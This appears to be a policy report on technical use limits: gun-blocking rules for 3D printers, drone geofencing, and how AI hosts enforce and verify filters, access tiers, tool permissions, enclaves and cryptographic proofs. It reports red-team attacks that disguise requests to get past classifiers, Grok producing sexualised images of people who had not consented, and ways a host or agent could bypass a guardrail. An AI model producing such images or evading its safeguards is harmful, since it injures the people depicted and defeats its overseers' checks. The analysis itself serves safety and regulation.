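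For several months, the limiter took away about half of what a miner could earn from a new card. It did much less for gamers, who kept paying far above list price through 2021. Miners could still buy cards from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, which said it would not block any workload. They also bought fewer of Nvidia's special mining chips than the company expected, with sales of $266 million in the quarter to August 2021 against a forecast of $400 million. Card prices fell in 2022 along with the price of cryptocurrency.

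### Drones near airports

DJI, a Chinese company, makes most of the world's small drones, and analysts usually put its share at around 70%. From about 2013 it programmed them to stay away from airports, and it later added other sensitive sites such as prisons and power stations. Recognizing a forbidden use was easier here than in the other four cases, because a drone already has its position from satellite navigation and only had to compare it with a stored map. In the strictest zones the motors would not start, and a drone approaching from outside stopped at the edge. A pilot with official permission to fly there still had to get DJI to unlock the zone.

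Some owners got around the limits built into drones, though most recreational flyers did not. By 2017, hobbyists were sharing and selling software that removed the limits from DJI drones, and people who built their own could use ArduPilot, open-source flight software that leaves such limits to the builder. Russian volunteers have since distributed altered DJI firmware to soldiers in Ukraine.

DJI eventually removed the block. On 13 January 2025 it announced that American pilots would instead get warnings they could dismiss, shown on maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace and had never required the block. DJI had made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier. It argued that regulators now had their own rules and tools, and that responsibility belonged to the pilot. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that the block mattered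 most for pilots who did not know the airspace rules.

Four days before the announcement, a DJI drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The pilot's lawyers said their client had relied on DJI's block, which hadn't worked. The area was under a temporary flight restriction for the fires, and a map-based block only covers places that somebody has added to the map.

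The FAA counted 411 illegal drone flights near airports in the first three months of 2025, about a quarter more than in the same period a year earlier. The increase would fit with the block having prevented some flights, but it is weak evidence either way, because the count comes from sightings, few of which identify the drone, and a scare about mystery drones over New Jersey had just made the public more likely to watch for them.

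### New York's rule for 3D printers

A desktop 3D printer builds objects from layers of melted plastic, and the cheapest ones cost about $200. Some people use one to make the frame of a handgun (the part that normally carries the serial number) or a small device that turns a pistol into an automatic weapon. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* reports that New York City police seizures of 3D-printed guns rose from about 100 in 2019 to over 600 in 2022. It is less clear how much of the wider problem comes from printers. California police recover about 11,000 homemade guns and conversion kits a year, but officials say mail-order kits are far more common than guns printed from scratch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026).

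New York's legislature put its rule into the state budget, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in May 2026. Under New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a printer must not start any job until a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" has checked the file and determined that it would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. This applies even to toys and replacement door handles. The law also counts machines that carve objects out of solid material as printers. New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans the sale of printers without this check. The attorney general can seek a court order against sellers, people who suffer damage can sue, and members of the gun industry face a civil penalty of $5,000 per product. Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences can buy a printer without the check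 if the attorney general approves.

The legislature did not know whether such an algorithm could work, so it required a working group of experts to study the question before the ban starts. The group has to convene within 90 days and recommend minimum standards within a year after that. State officials then have nine months to write the rules, and the ban starts one year after the rules. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) puts that start at about 2029. If the group finds that blocking isn't technologically feasible, no rules follow until it reverses that finding. The group has no duty to work in public, according to EFF, which worries that printer manufacturers could steer it.

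#### What the algorithm has to do

A 3D printer has little information about the object it is making. A program called a slicer cuts the user's 3D model into layers and writes a list of movements for the printer to follow, such as "go from here to there while pushing out plastic". When EFF sliced a simple rectangular block with a few holes, the list ran to 173,490 lines.

A check could run on the printer, but its processor is usually too weak to rebuild the shape from the movement instructions it receives, so the printer would have to send every job to a server. The check would work better in the slicer, which holds the complete model. The printer would then have to accept only files with the approved slicer's digital signature. Owners could no longer choose their own software, and a manufacturer could use the same lock to restrict them to its own plastic.

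The simplest way to recognise a gun part is to compare the file's digital fingerprint with a list of known files, but this fails if someone changes the file at all. The alternative is to compare shapes. The Columbia project tested three ways of doing so on 28 designs for devices that make Glock pistols fully automatic. The testers rotated the designs, roughened their surfaces and rebuilt them from scratch, producing about 9,200 disguised versions. Fingerprints did no better than chance. The best shape test calculates how an object's surface would vibrate, a bit like identifying a bell by its note, and rotating or rescaling the object doesn't change the result. It missed 2 of about 4,000 devices, wrongly flagged none of 1,000 harmless objects, and took about a tenth of a second per file.

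That result is better than most critics of the law would have predicted, and it rules out the strongest claim, that shape recognition cannot work at all. But a test with 1,000 harmless objects can only show that the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3%, and the project's target is 0.01%, thirty times lower. The test also covered only one small class of device, while New York's rule covers any major component of a firearm. The complete 3D model was available in the test, and the detectors would not recognize a new design.

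Software described in *C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) sorted images of printable objects into ten classes, including pistols, cups and toy guns, with up to 93.6% accuracy. All the images came from the same 22 object models, so the software was never tested on an unfamiliar gun. When it used camera views of a simulated print instead of the design file, its best accuracy was 78.4%, and it typically classified the object about 70% of the way through the print.

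Blocking works less well when harmless objects resemble dangerous ones. In *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop AI models that turn a photograph into a printable shape from making weapons, lock-picking keys and similar objects. Combining several filters cut the harmful output below 1% but also blocked 11% of harmless requests. Printers are a different setting but present the same difficulty, since a switch for a gun's safety catch looks much like a switch for a door. Such AI models also make it easier for an unskilled person to produce a shape that no library contains.

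#### Firmware that anyone can replace

Weinberg (2026), who oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, argues that better recognition would not make the rule work. Most desktop printers descend from open-source designs, and owners expect to modify them. Most also run open-source software, so one altered version would let everybody get around the rule, as with GNU Radio and the broadcast flag. Weinberg contrasts this with paper printers, which come from a few companies that fight owners who tamper with them. The security writer Bruce Schneier makes the same point in *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), comparing the rule to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and music.

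Users could get around the check without replacing the firmware. Fabbaloo suggests printing an elephant with a gun part attached to its side, then cutting the elephant off. People could also order a printer from a state with no such rule or keep an old one. New York's sales ban applies to sellers and sets no penalty for an owner who later removes the check, though the working group must recommend safeguards against circumvention.

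Supporters are betting that the extra trouble will discourage most would-be gun makers, according to Farrar in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*, quotes gun-control advocates who say that printers give children and convicted felons a way to get guns they could not buy. A fifteen-year-old who downloads a well-known design and presses print would run into the block. It would do far less against someone making guns to sell, who has to replace the firmware only once to get around it. Neither side has shown which of the two accounts for more of the guns that police seize, a figure that would settle much of this argument.

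Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the association supports the legislation but also that "it's not going to work". Some companies already screen files voluntarily. Thingiverse, a large library of printable designs, uses AI to flag suspicious uploads and has a person make the decision, according to Tom's Hardware. Because this check happens at the library, replacing a printer's firmware doesn't affect it.

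### California's two laws

California followed with AB 2047, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September 2026. The bill had lost most of its force by then. EFF had criticized an earlier version for making it a crime to disable the block, which could have applied to anyone who installed open-source firmware. According to a California Senate committee, a later draft limited the crime to people who intended to make firearms. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), contains no such crime. The legislature also dropped mandatory manufacturer attestations and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026).

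The remaining requirement depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. From July 2027, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking the printing of firearms on 3D printers. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has up to two years to issue its own requirements. The ban on selling non-compliant printers begins a year after that, which could easily be 2030 or later. If ASTM has not published one by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never take effect. Owners can keep the printers they have, but the text bans any transfer "for consideration" of a printer without the block, so reselling an old one could eventually become unlawful.

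On 10 September 2026, a federal judge struck down Delaware's ban on making guns with 3D printers but upheld its limits on sharing the files, according to CoastTV's *Federal judge strikes down Delaware ghost gun restrictions as unconstitutional*. The ruling doesn't bind New York or California. But if other courts agree that people have a constitutional right to make a gun at home, states will find it harder to justify requiring 3D printers to block it.

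California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which Newsom signed in October 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places a duty on operating systems. They must ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account and tell apps, on request, whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. The law doesn't require proof of age, so users can give a false one. As signed, it applied to anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system and didn't exempt open-source ones such as Linux, which volunteers often maintain and any user can alter. MidnightBSD, a small open-source project, responded by changing its licence to bar Californians from using it. In Colorado, Matt Ball, the sponsor of a similar bill, suggested exempting open-source software. The FCC had also faced the choice of whether to exempt open-source products when it regulated television receivers.

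### Makers, recognition and motive

| Product | Who makes it | Recognising the forbidden use | Evaders' motive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper telephones | Anyone could sell encryption without it | Easy, though the check was forgeable | Strong for criminals; other buyers simply chose rival products | Few private buyers; over by 1996 |
| Copiers and image editors | Few copier makers, many software makers | Very easy, since notes carry a mark | Strong, but for few people | Still in use; home printers still make fakes |
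| Nvidia cards | One company, with one big rival | Fairly easy, one fixed algorithm | Strong, since mining paid daily | Full bypass after about 15 months |
| DJI drones | One dominant company | Very easy, a position on a map | Weak for most pilots | DJI dropped the block in the US in 2025 |
| 3D printers | Many, including hobbyists at home | Hard, especially for new designs | Strong for sellers of guns, weaker for the curious | Not yet in force |

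Having few makers helps a block get into products quickly. Nvidia could change most of its new desktop cards within months, and nobody could build a rival card at home. But having few makers did not keep the block working, because miners needed only one program to get around it, and the people who wrote that program already had thousands of potential customers.

Uses were easiest to recognise when somebody controlled the thing being recognised. Central banks print a pattern of five circles on their banknotes that copiers can detect, and the Ethereum network set the puzzle that graphics cards solved to mine its currency. People who design guns for home printing will not add a mark for the printer to detect, and a sexual image of a real person carries no mark showing whether that person consented.

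Of the three factors, motive seems to matter most, at least among these cases. Banknote detection has lasted more than twenty years, even though a determined person can get around it in minutes, because almost no copier owners want to. Cryptocurrency mining made money every day, so people attacked the limiter at once. For 3D printers, how well a block works depends on the mix of curious teenagers and people making guns for sale.

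DJI's case is an exception to the pattern, since it had a dominant maker, an easy recognition task and mostly unmotivated users, and the block still ended. DJI had installed it voluntarily and could remove it. New York's statute would take away manufacturers' choice over whether to install or keep a block, which is the main thing a legal duty adds to a voluntary scheme.

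## How can the software that runs a model enforce a limit?

DJI could put a map in every drone, but each drone belonged to its owner once it was sold. Every request to a hosted model goes through the host's own machines, so the host can check it at several points. If a user uploads a photograph of a neighbour to a hosted image service and asks for a picture of her without clothes, the service can refuse at any stage, from checking the account to checking the finished picture.

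### Who is asking, where and how often

Hosts can first enforce limits through accounts, which they sort into access tiers that open or close whole features. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has six tiers for customers who send requests from their own programs, and Ansari lists the payments that qualify for them, from $5 to $1,000. A payment method or an identity document gives the host somebody to hold responsible, but the host still doesn't know what that person wants. X put Grok's image tools behind a paywall in January 2026 and said this would help ensure that abusers "can be held accountable", according to The Tech Portal's *X restricts Grok's image generation after global deepfake outcry* (2026).

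Tiers also fail when users can reach a restricted feature without passing the check. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), found that accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could still, in some circumstances, access pornography that X had restricted to adults. X has since fixed the problem.

Geographic limits usually rely on the internet address a request comes from to get a rough location. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that X blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing only in places where they are illegal, and that the company behind Grok later stopped users in Britain from making pornography with the separate Grok chatbot. A user can get around such a limit by sending traffic through another country.

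An address also can't reveal citizenship. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* says the company switched both off for everyone instead of trying to apply a nationality rule on a shared cloud service. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says the government later let a select group of organisations use Mythos 5 again. That rule was much easier to apply because the host only needed a list of customers.

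Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make. According to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 a minute and its highest 4,000. Rate limits would slow down anyone producing sexual images in bulk, which matters when a service makes as many as Grok did. Thubron (2026), in *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people*, cites an estimate of 6,700 an hour. Rate limits don't stop someone from making a single sexual image of a neighbour, because they count requests regardless of content. They are more useful against people who attack the filters, since finding a weakness can take thousands of attempts.

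### The words, the photograph and the finished picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company filters a request to its current image generator:

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator.
2. A separate safety model checks the text and any uploaded photograph, including what the two mean in combination.
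3. The image generator makes the picture.
4. The safety model checks the picture before the user receives it.

The words "without clothes" would probably stop the request at step 1. Step 2 might still catch a more innocent phrase, because the phrase could mean something different next to a photograph of a clothed woman. Step 4 can recognise nudity however the user worded the request. No step can establish whether the neighbour agreed.

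As with gun designs, a filter can match digital fingerprints only against files already catalogued. To detect anything new, it needs a classifier, a model trained to sort content into categories. Anthropic (2026) reports that between January and June it sent the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material 12,614 reports of user-uploaded images found by fingerprint and 2,018 reports of ones found by a classifier. A newly generated image has not been catalogued, so the image generator's host has to rely on classifiers.

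Classifiers differ widely in what they flag as unsafe. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compared four of them on the same 7.94 million images, and the share flagged ranged from 1.21% to 12.76%. Classifiers also miss whatever their categories leave out. In *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026), Microsoft's commercial image filter flagged none of 100 deepfake faces. The filter is designed to detect categories such as sexual content and violence, and a fake face need not contain either.

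#### How well deployed filters work

OpenAI tested its image filters with prompts that it wrote to produce forbidden pictures. The larger of the two Images 2.5 models showed the user an unsafe picture for 1.09% of them. This rate makes the filters look slightly more effective than they are, because 77% of the prompts led to a harmless picture. Of the cases where something had to be blocked, about one in twenty got through. For sexual content, the filters blocked 89.1% of prompts and let through 0.52%. But OpenAI puts compromising depictions of real people in a mixed category with a rate of 1.64%, so the 0.52% rate may not apply to the neighbour's case.

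Checking both the prompt and the picture helps because the two checks miss different things. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Images 2.0, reports that the generator made 685 forbidden pictures during testing. The prompt check would have caught 529 of them and the image check 598. Together they would have caught 658, all but 27.

The best published figures for ordinary traffic concern text. Anthropic filters conversations for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and took 23.7% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduced both the added refusals and the added computing. It checks every exchange with very little computing by reusing signals the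 model produced while writing its answer, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

People paid to attack this system spent over 1,700 hours on it, and none found one method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to defeat, though experts outside the paid programme did find such methods against an intermediate version. Attackers mostly disguise the request or the answer, which tends to make the model perform worse. Its score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with another.

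Grok shows how much software limits depend on the host's effort. X's first restriction, in January 2026, stopped free users from requesting image edits in public replies, but Thubron notes that the same feature stayed open on the website, in the X app and in the separate Grok app. After X announced broader curbs, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked the Grok chatbot for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not consented. It complied in 45 of 55 cases, and in 29 of 43 later that month, according to NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that two American attorneys general sued Musk's companies in November,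 arguing that the companies had avoided safeguards when designing Grok.

### Tools an agent may call

An agent is a model that can use other programs to carry out a task. Image generators are starting to work this way. Images 2.0, for example, has a mode that can search the web before generating an image. An agent with enough freedom could find the neighbour's photograph on a social network, edit it and post the result.

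To use a tool, the model writes a short structured message with the tool's name and its inputs, such as a web address. The serving software checks this message against a list of rules before it runs anything. The rules might let the agent search the web but not open social network profiles, or require the user to approve each post. Hosts can also run the tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a program can't reach other files or systems. All four large providers in Ansari's survey offer rules for tool calls, but only OpenAI supplies a sandbox, while the others leave customers to build their own.

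Rules on tool calls are more dependable than content filters because a tool call has a fixed form, so the software doesn't have to guess what "open this address" means. But the software can't recognise the purpose of a call, since fetching a neighbour's photograph for a birthday card takes the same call as fetching it to do harm. A general tool, such as one that runs any code the agent writes, can also do much of what the forbidden tools do unless the sandbox prevents it.

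### Closing the account

A host that stores requests can look for patterns that no single request reveals, such as a user who makes a forbidden picture through a series of small edits. It can then warn the user, slow the account down or close it. These steps come too late if the user already has the picture, and the user may open another account.

It also requires the host to keep people's requests. Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attacks on its filters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this change "carries real costs for us with customers".

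Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of those bans, or about 11%. In the previous six months, it reversed 1,700 of 52,000, or about 3%, according to Anthropic. These rates don't show what share of all bans were wrong, because most banned users never appealed. Those users may have broken the rules, run automated accounts, or not cared enough to fill in the form.

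### Ansari's twenty controls

Ansari tried to work out which controls on running models a regulator could require today. The September 2026 taxonomy covers twenty: six that monitor use, seven that verify claims about it and seven that enforce limits. The evidence comes from academic papers and the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Each control gets one of four ratings:

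| Rating | Meaning | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already sells or uses the technical building blocks | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing, for perhaps five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | Only an academic idea | 1 |

All seven enforcement controls are in the top group, "deployable", including filters, access tiers, tool permissions, rate limits, geographic limits and suspension. The weaker ratings mostly went to ways of proving to an outsider what a host's machines have done. "Deployable" means that a company could install the control soon, not that the control would satisfy a regulator or withstand an attack.

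For that reason, Ansari's separate ratings against hostile developers, hosts, users and fine-tuners matter more. Ansari rated output filters adequate in only two of the twelve combinations of party and resources, against a user with few resources and against a host with few resources. Against a host with the resources of a state, Ansari rated seventeen of the twenty controls inadequate and none adequate.

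The other three were rated partial. Two rely on cryptographic signatures that are hard to forge. The third, rate limiting, got its rating on the argument that even a state would have to use a commercial platform to operate at scale. That rating seems generous, because a state with enough chips would not need a commercial platform.

Ansari rated filters inadequate against someone with moderate resources who fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning removes the parts of a control that are inside the model. Ansari deliberately gave no credit for parts outside the model, so the rating is too harsh for a service that keeps its filter separate from the model and about right for a downloaded copy.

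Ansari assigned all the ratings alone. A second person then rated seven of the twenty controls for readiness and agreed on five. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. That version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and the stricter version gave 0.53. In both disagreements, the second rater placed a control from the top group one step lower, so the headline count could just as well have been thirteen. The second rater did not check the ratings of how well controls hold up against hostile parties, which involve more judgement.

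### Ten million requests a day

A filter that makes few mistakes can still block mostly legitimate requests if forbidden ones are rare. Suppose an image service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden, and its filter catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. The filter would block 95 forbidden requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocked would be legitimate.

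The result depends heavily on how common the forbidden use is:

| Forbidden share of requests | Forbidden, stopped | Forbidden, missed | Legitimate, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 500 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 9,900 |

The same filter works well on a service full of abusers but poorly on an ordinary one, where most of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Improving detection would hardly help the ordinary service, since catching 99% of abusive requests would stop only four more a day. For half of the blocked requests to be abusive, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

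A second check gets closer to this. If a slower classifier reviews the 10,095 blocked requests and upholds the block on 95% of the forbidden ones and 1% of the legitimate ones, the service stops 90 forbidden requests and about 100 legitimate ones. This calculation assumes that the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic, but the reduction in wrongly blocked requests is why Anthropic and others arrange filters in stages. Human reviewers could do the second check instead, but at a minute per request they would need about 170 hours of work every day, which would be costly.

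### What a duty to filter has to specify

Almost any filter would satisfy a law that simply requires "a filter." The rule has to limit both unsafe results and wrongful refusals, because hosts can easily reduce one by increasing the other. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) gives an example from its 2025 image generator. In one set of test conversations, the filters alone let through unsafe results 3.1% of the time and wrongly refused 10.1% of acceptable requests. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse, unsafe results fell to 2.5% but wrongful refusals rose to 17%. A regulator who measures only unsafe pictures would push every host towards the second setting. OpenAI's report on Images 2.5 doesn't include a wrongful refusal rate for ordinary traffic, so outsiders can't tell how that product balances the two errors.

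The share of forbidden requests that end in a forbidden picture is a fairer test than the share of forbidden pictures caught, because it doesn't penalise a host for preventing the problem earlier. Under a requirement to catch 95% of forbidden pictures, the standard mode of Images 2.0 would pass at 96.1% and the mode that searches the web would fail at 87.5%. Yet the web-search mode showed testers slightly fewer forbidden pictures, 0.8% against 0.9%, because it was better at turning bad requests into harmless pictures, which left the filters only the harder cases.

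Someone also has to write the test requests and keep changing them, or hosts will tune their filters to a known list. A host's monitoring can't distinguish independent testers from abusers, so testers need protection from rate limits and bans. Proving that the filter also runs between tests requires other technology.

Lawmakers then have to decide how much failure to tolerate. Anthropic believes the US government acted against Fable 5 because officials had learned of one narrow way around the model's filters for cyberattacks. The company argued that no developer can currently prevent every bypass, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt new releases. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, but the published tests support its claim that developers can't yet prevent every bypass.

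Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the government withdrew its order after 18 days, once Anthropic had added one more filter and federal testers had reviewed it. The new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic says it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Officials had evidence of the bypass, but no one was counting the programmers who would lose time to these mistaken flags.

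A rule must specify who runs the filter and where. Ansari points out that the four providers offer different kinds of filtering. Anthropic filters on its own servers, Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Google lets customers set thresholds, and OpenAI offers a free checking service that a customer's program has to call. A provider could meet a duty to "provide" a filter by offering a service that customers never call. The duty must also cover every route to the model. Otherwise a host could guard only one, as X did at first.

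People need to know when the filter blocks them and have a way to object. Fable 5 users get a notice and an answer from an older model, so a false alarm does less harm. An image service could similarly offer a clothed version. If a consenting adult wanted the original picture, the appeal process would have to let them prove consent, and the law would need to set a deadline for the decision.

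## How can an outsider check that the required software is running?

A regulator's test requests can't show whether a host keeps its filter on between tests. Remote attestation helps outsiders check this by having a chip sign a statement about the software it has loaded. Newer methods prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

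Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out how attestation operates on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Nvidia publishes few details, so they relied on its patents, its driver code and their own experiments. The process goes roughly like this:

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip and signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
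2. When the chip starts, permanent code inside it loads the firmware, checks Nvidia's signature on it and measures it. Measuring means calculating a hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters any part of the input.
3. The chip derives a second key from these measurements, for signing reports.
4. A verifier, which is a program that the customer or regulator trusts, asks for a report. It sends a fresh random number with the request, so the host can't replay an old report from a day when everything was in order.
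5. The chip returns a signed report with 64 slots for measurements.
6. The verifier traces the signatures back to Nvidia and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved values. One mismatch is enough to fail the chip.

The H100's report covers the chip's firmware and settings. An image filter is usually part of the serving software, which starts on the computer's main processor, so the verifier also needs a report from that processor. Intel describes using both reports with its own processors, where one service checks Intel's part and another checks Nvidia's. A draft standard by Kostal et al. (2026), *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, combines the two checks and treats the machine as trustworthy only if every component passes.

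The regulator also has to know which measurement belongs to a program that contains the filter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends letting all parties read the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets the same file. The regulator can then calculate the approved measurement without relying on the host. The weights need a similar check, because the program usually loads them after the chip has measured it. Unless the program compares the weights with a known hash, the host could swap in another model without changing the report.

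### Keeping the operator out

A measurement taken at startup is of little use if the operator can change the program afterward. A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, prevents such changes. The hardware stops the operating system from reading or changing the program's memory and disables the debugging tools that programmers normally use to inspect a running program.

On the H100, Nvidia can fence off about 90% of the chip's memory in this way. The wiring between the main processor and the AI chip is exposed, so the two agree on keys and encrypt the data they exchange. The chip doesn't encrypt its own memory. Nvidia assumes that nobody will open the chip package to read that memory, which Gu and colleagues say the industry considers highly impractical.

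Nvidia's two latest generations of data-centre chips, Hopper and Blackwell, support enclaves, and Red Hat (2026) says the next, Rubin, will too. The largest models need several chips at once. When Gu and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had disabled enclaves that span several H100s, but its *Release Notes* for its packaged version of the technology now list a multi-chip H100 set-up.

Few users of hosted models can ask for an attestation, however. Ansari found that none of the four large providers offered one through its standard interface, although Google and Amazon rent out enclaves to customers who want to build their own service. Ansari attributes this to what providers choose to sell, not to missing technology. If so, a legal duty to offer attestations could change the situation fairly quickly, and Ansari allows two to three years for it.

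### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that attests that an AI agent is running a particular safety filter, or guardrail. It is meant for people who talk to an agent run by a stranger who claims to use a well-known guardrail but doesn't want to reveal the agent's instructions.

One solution is a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail and passes every message to and from the agent. The enclave measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent inside it. With each answer, the enclave can sign a document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and answer. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with the one in the document, checks that the hash matches the conversation, and checks the signature against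 the cloud company's public key.

The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's enclaves. In 210 tests, they changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed document or the text of the answer, and the check caught every change. These tests show that the parts are connected correctly, but not how well the system would withstand someone looking for a flaw in the wrapper.

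Running inside the enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Signing took another 0.1 seconds, and checking a signature took 0.005 seconds. The enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary machine that could run the agent, which cost $0.0104. The extra cost matters to a hobbyist running a chatbot but hardly at all to a host that already rents AI chips for dollars an hour.

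Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test, and 41% of its alarms were false. The signed document would look just as valid if the guardrail had misjudged the answer. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and test against it until something gets past. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of written instructions.

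In the experiment, Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers, which the wrapper contacted over the internet. The signature therefore proves only that the wrapper asked that company for a judgement, and the user has to trust the company to have run the right model.

Jin and colleagues consider a user who wants the guardrail on, but a regulator would also have to deal with users who want it off. Somebody who asks for a naked picture of a neighbour won't check the signature or report a missing one. The regulator would have to require someone else to check, such as the app store that distributes the service. Each check takes five thousandths of a second, so the computing would cost very little.

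### Proving the arithmetic

Attestation requires an outsider to trust the chipmaker instead of the host, but a cryptographic proof of inference requires trusting neither. The host publishes a commitment to its model, which works like a fingerprint of the weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the model with that fingerprint produces that answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

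Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the work, because a random test catches wrong arithmetic. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the host claims that the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), multiplied by the table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random pair, say (1, 3):

- Multiplying the second table by the pair gives (23, 31), and multiplying the first table by that gives (85, 193).
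- Multiplying the claimed result by the pair also gives (85, 193), so the claim passes.
- If the host had changed the 50 to 51, the last number would be 196, and the claim would fail.

For tables with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, this test takes about a thousandth of the work of multiplying them. Proof systems for AI models use similar but more elaborate tests, and link the tests so that the checker needs only the fingerprint and the proof.

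Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. Ordinary AI chips round their results slightly differently depending on how they group the work, so the host must first replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, then record and commit to every intermediate step. For a text of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), a model with 32 billion weights produces about 600 billion numbers to record.

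Proofs have become much faster. An older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for a model with seven billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for about six cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The whole-number version of the model also chooses the same next token as the original only 86% of the time, although whole-number versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests.

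Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a model with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion. It proves about 111 tokens a second on one H100, in passages of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof confirms only the token that follows the passage. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices that most chatbots make among likely words.

In September 2026, Ansari estimated that such proofs were five to ten years from routine use, because they cost far too much for the largest models. FlashProve suggests that this estimate was too long, but proving every answer would still be too expensive, since a host with Sable's overhead would need more than forty times as many chips. A regulator could instead require proofs for a random sample. The host would publish a fingerprint of every answer before learning which ones it had to prove. If it had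 to prove one answer in a thousand at fifty times the normal cost, its computing bill would rise by about 5%. It would also have to serve the whole-number version to everyone, because it wouldn't know in advance which answers would be picked.

Proofs can also leak a company's secret weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights but can safely serve only a limited number of batches from one commitment. A successor, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), removes that limit by hiding the weights separately in every proof. However, the host must store about 32 bytes per weight, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model of FlashProve's size.

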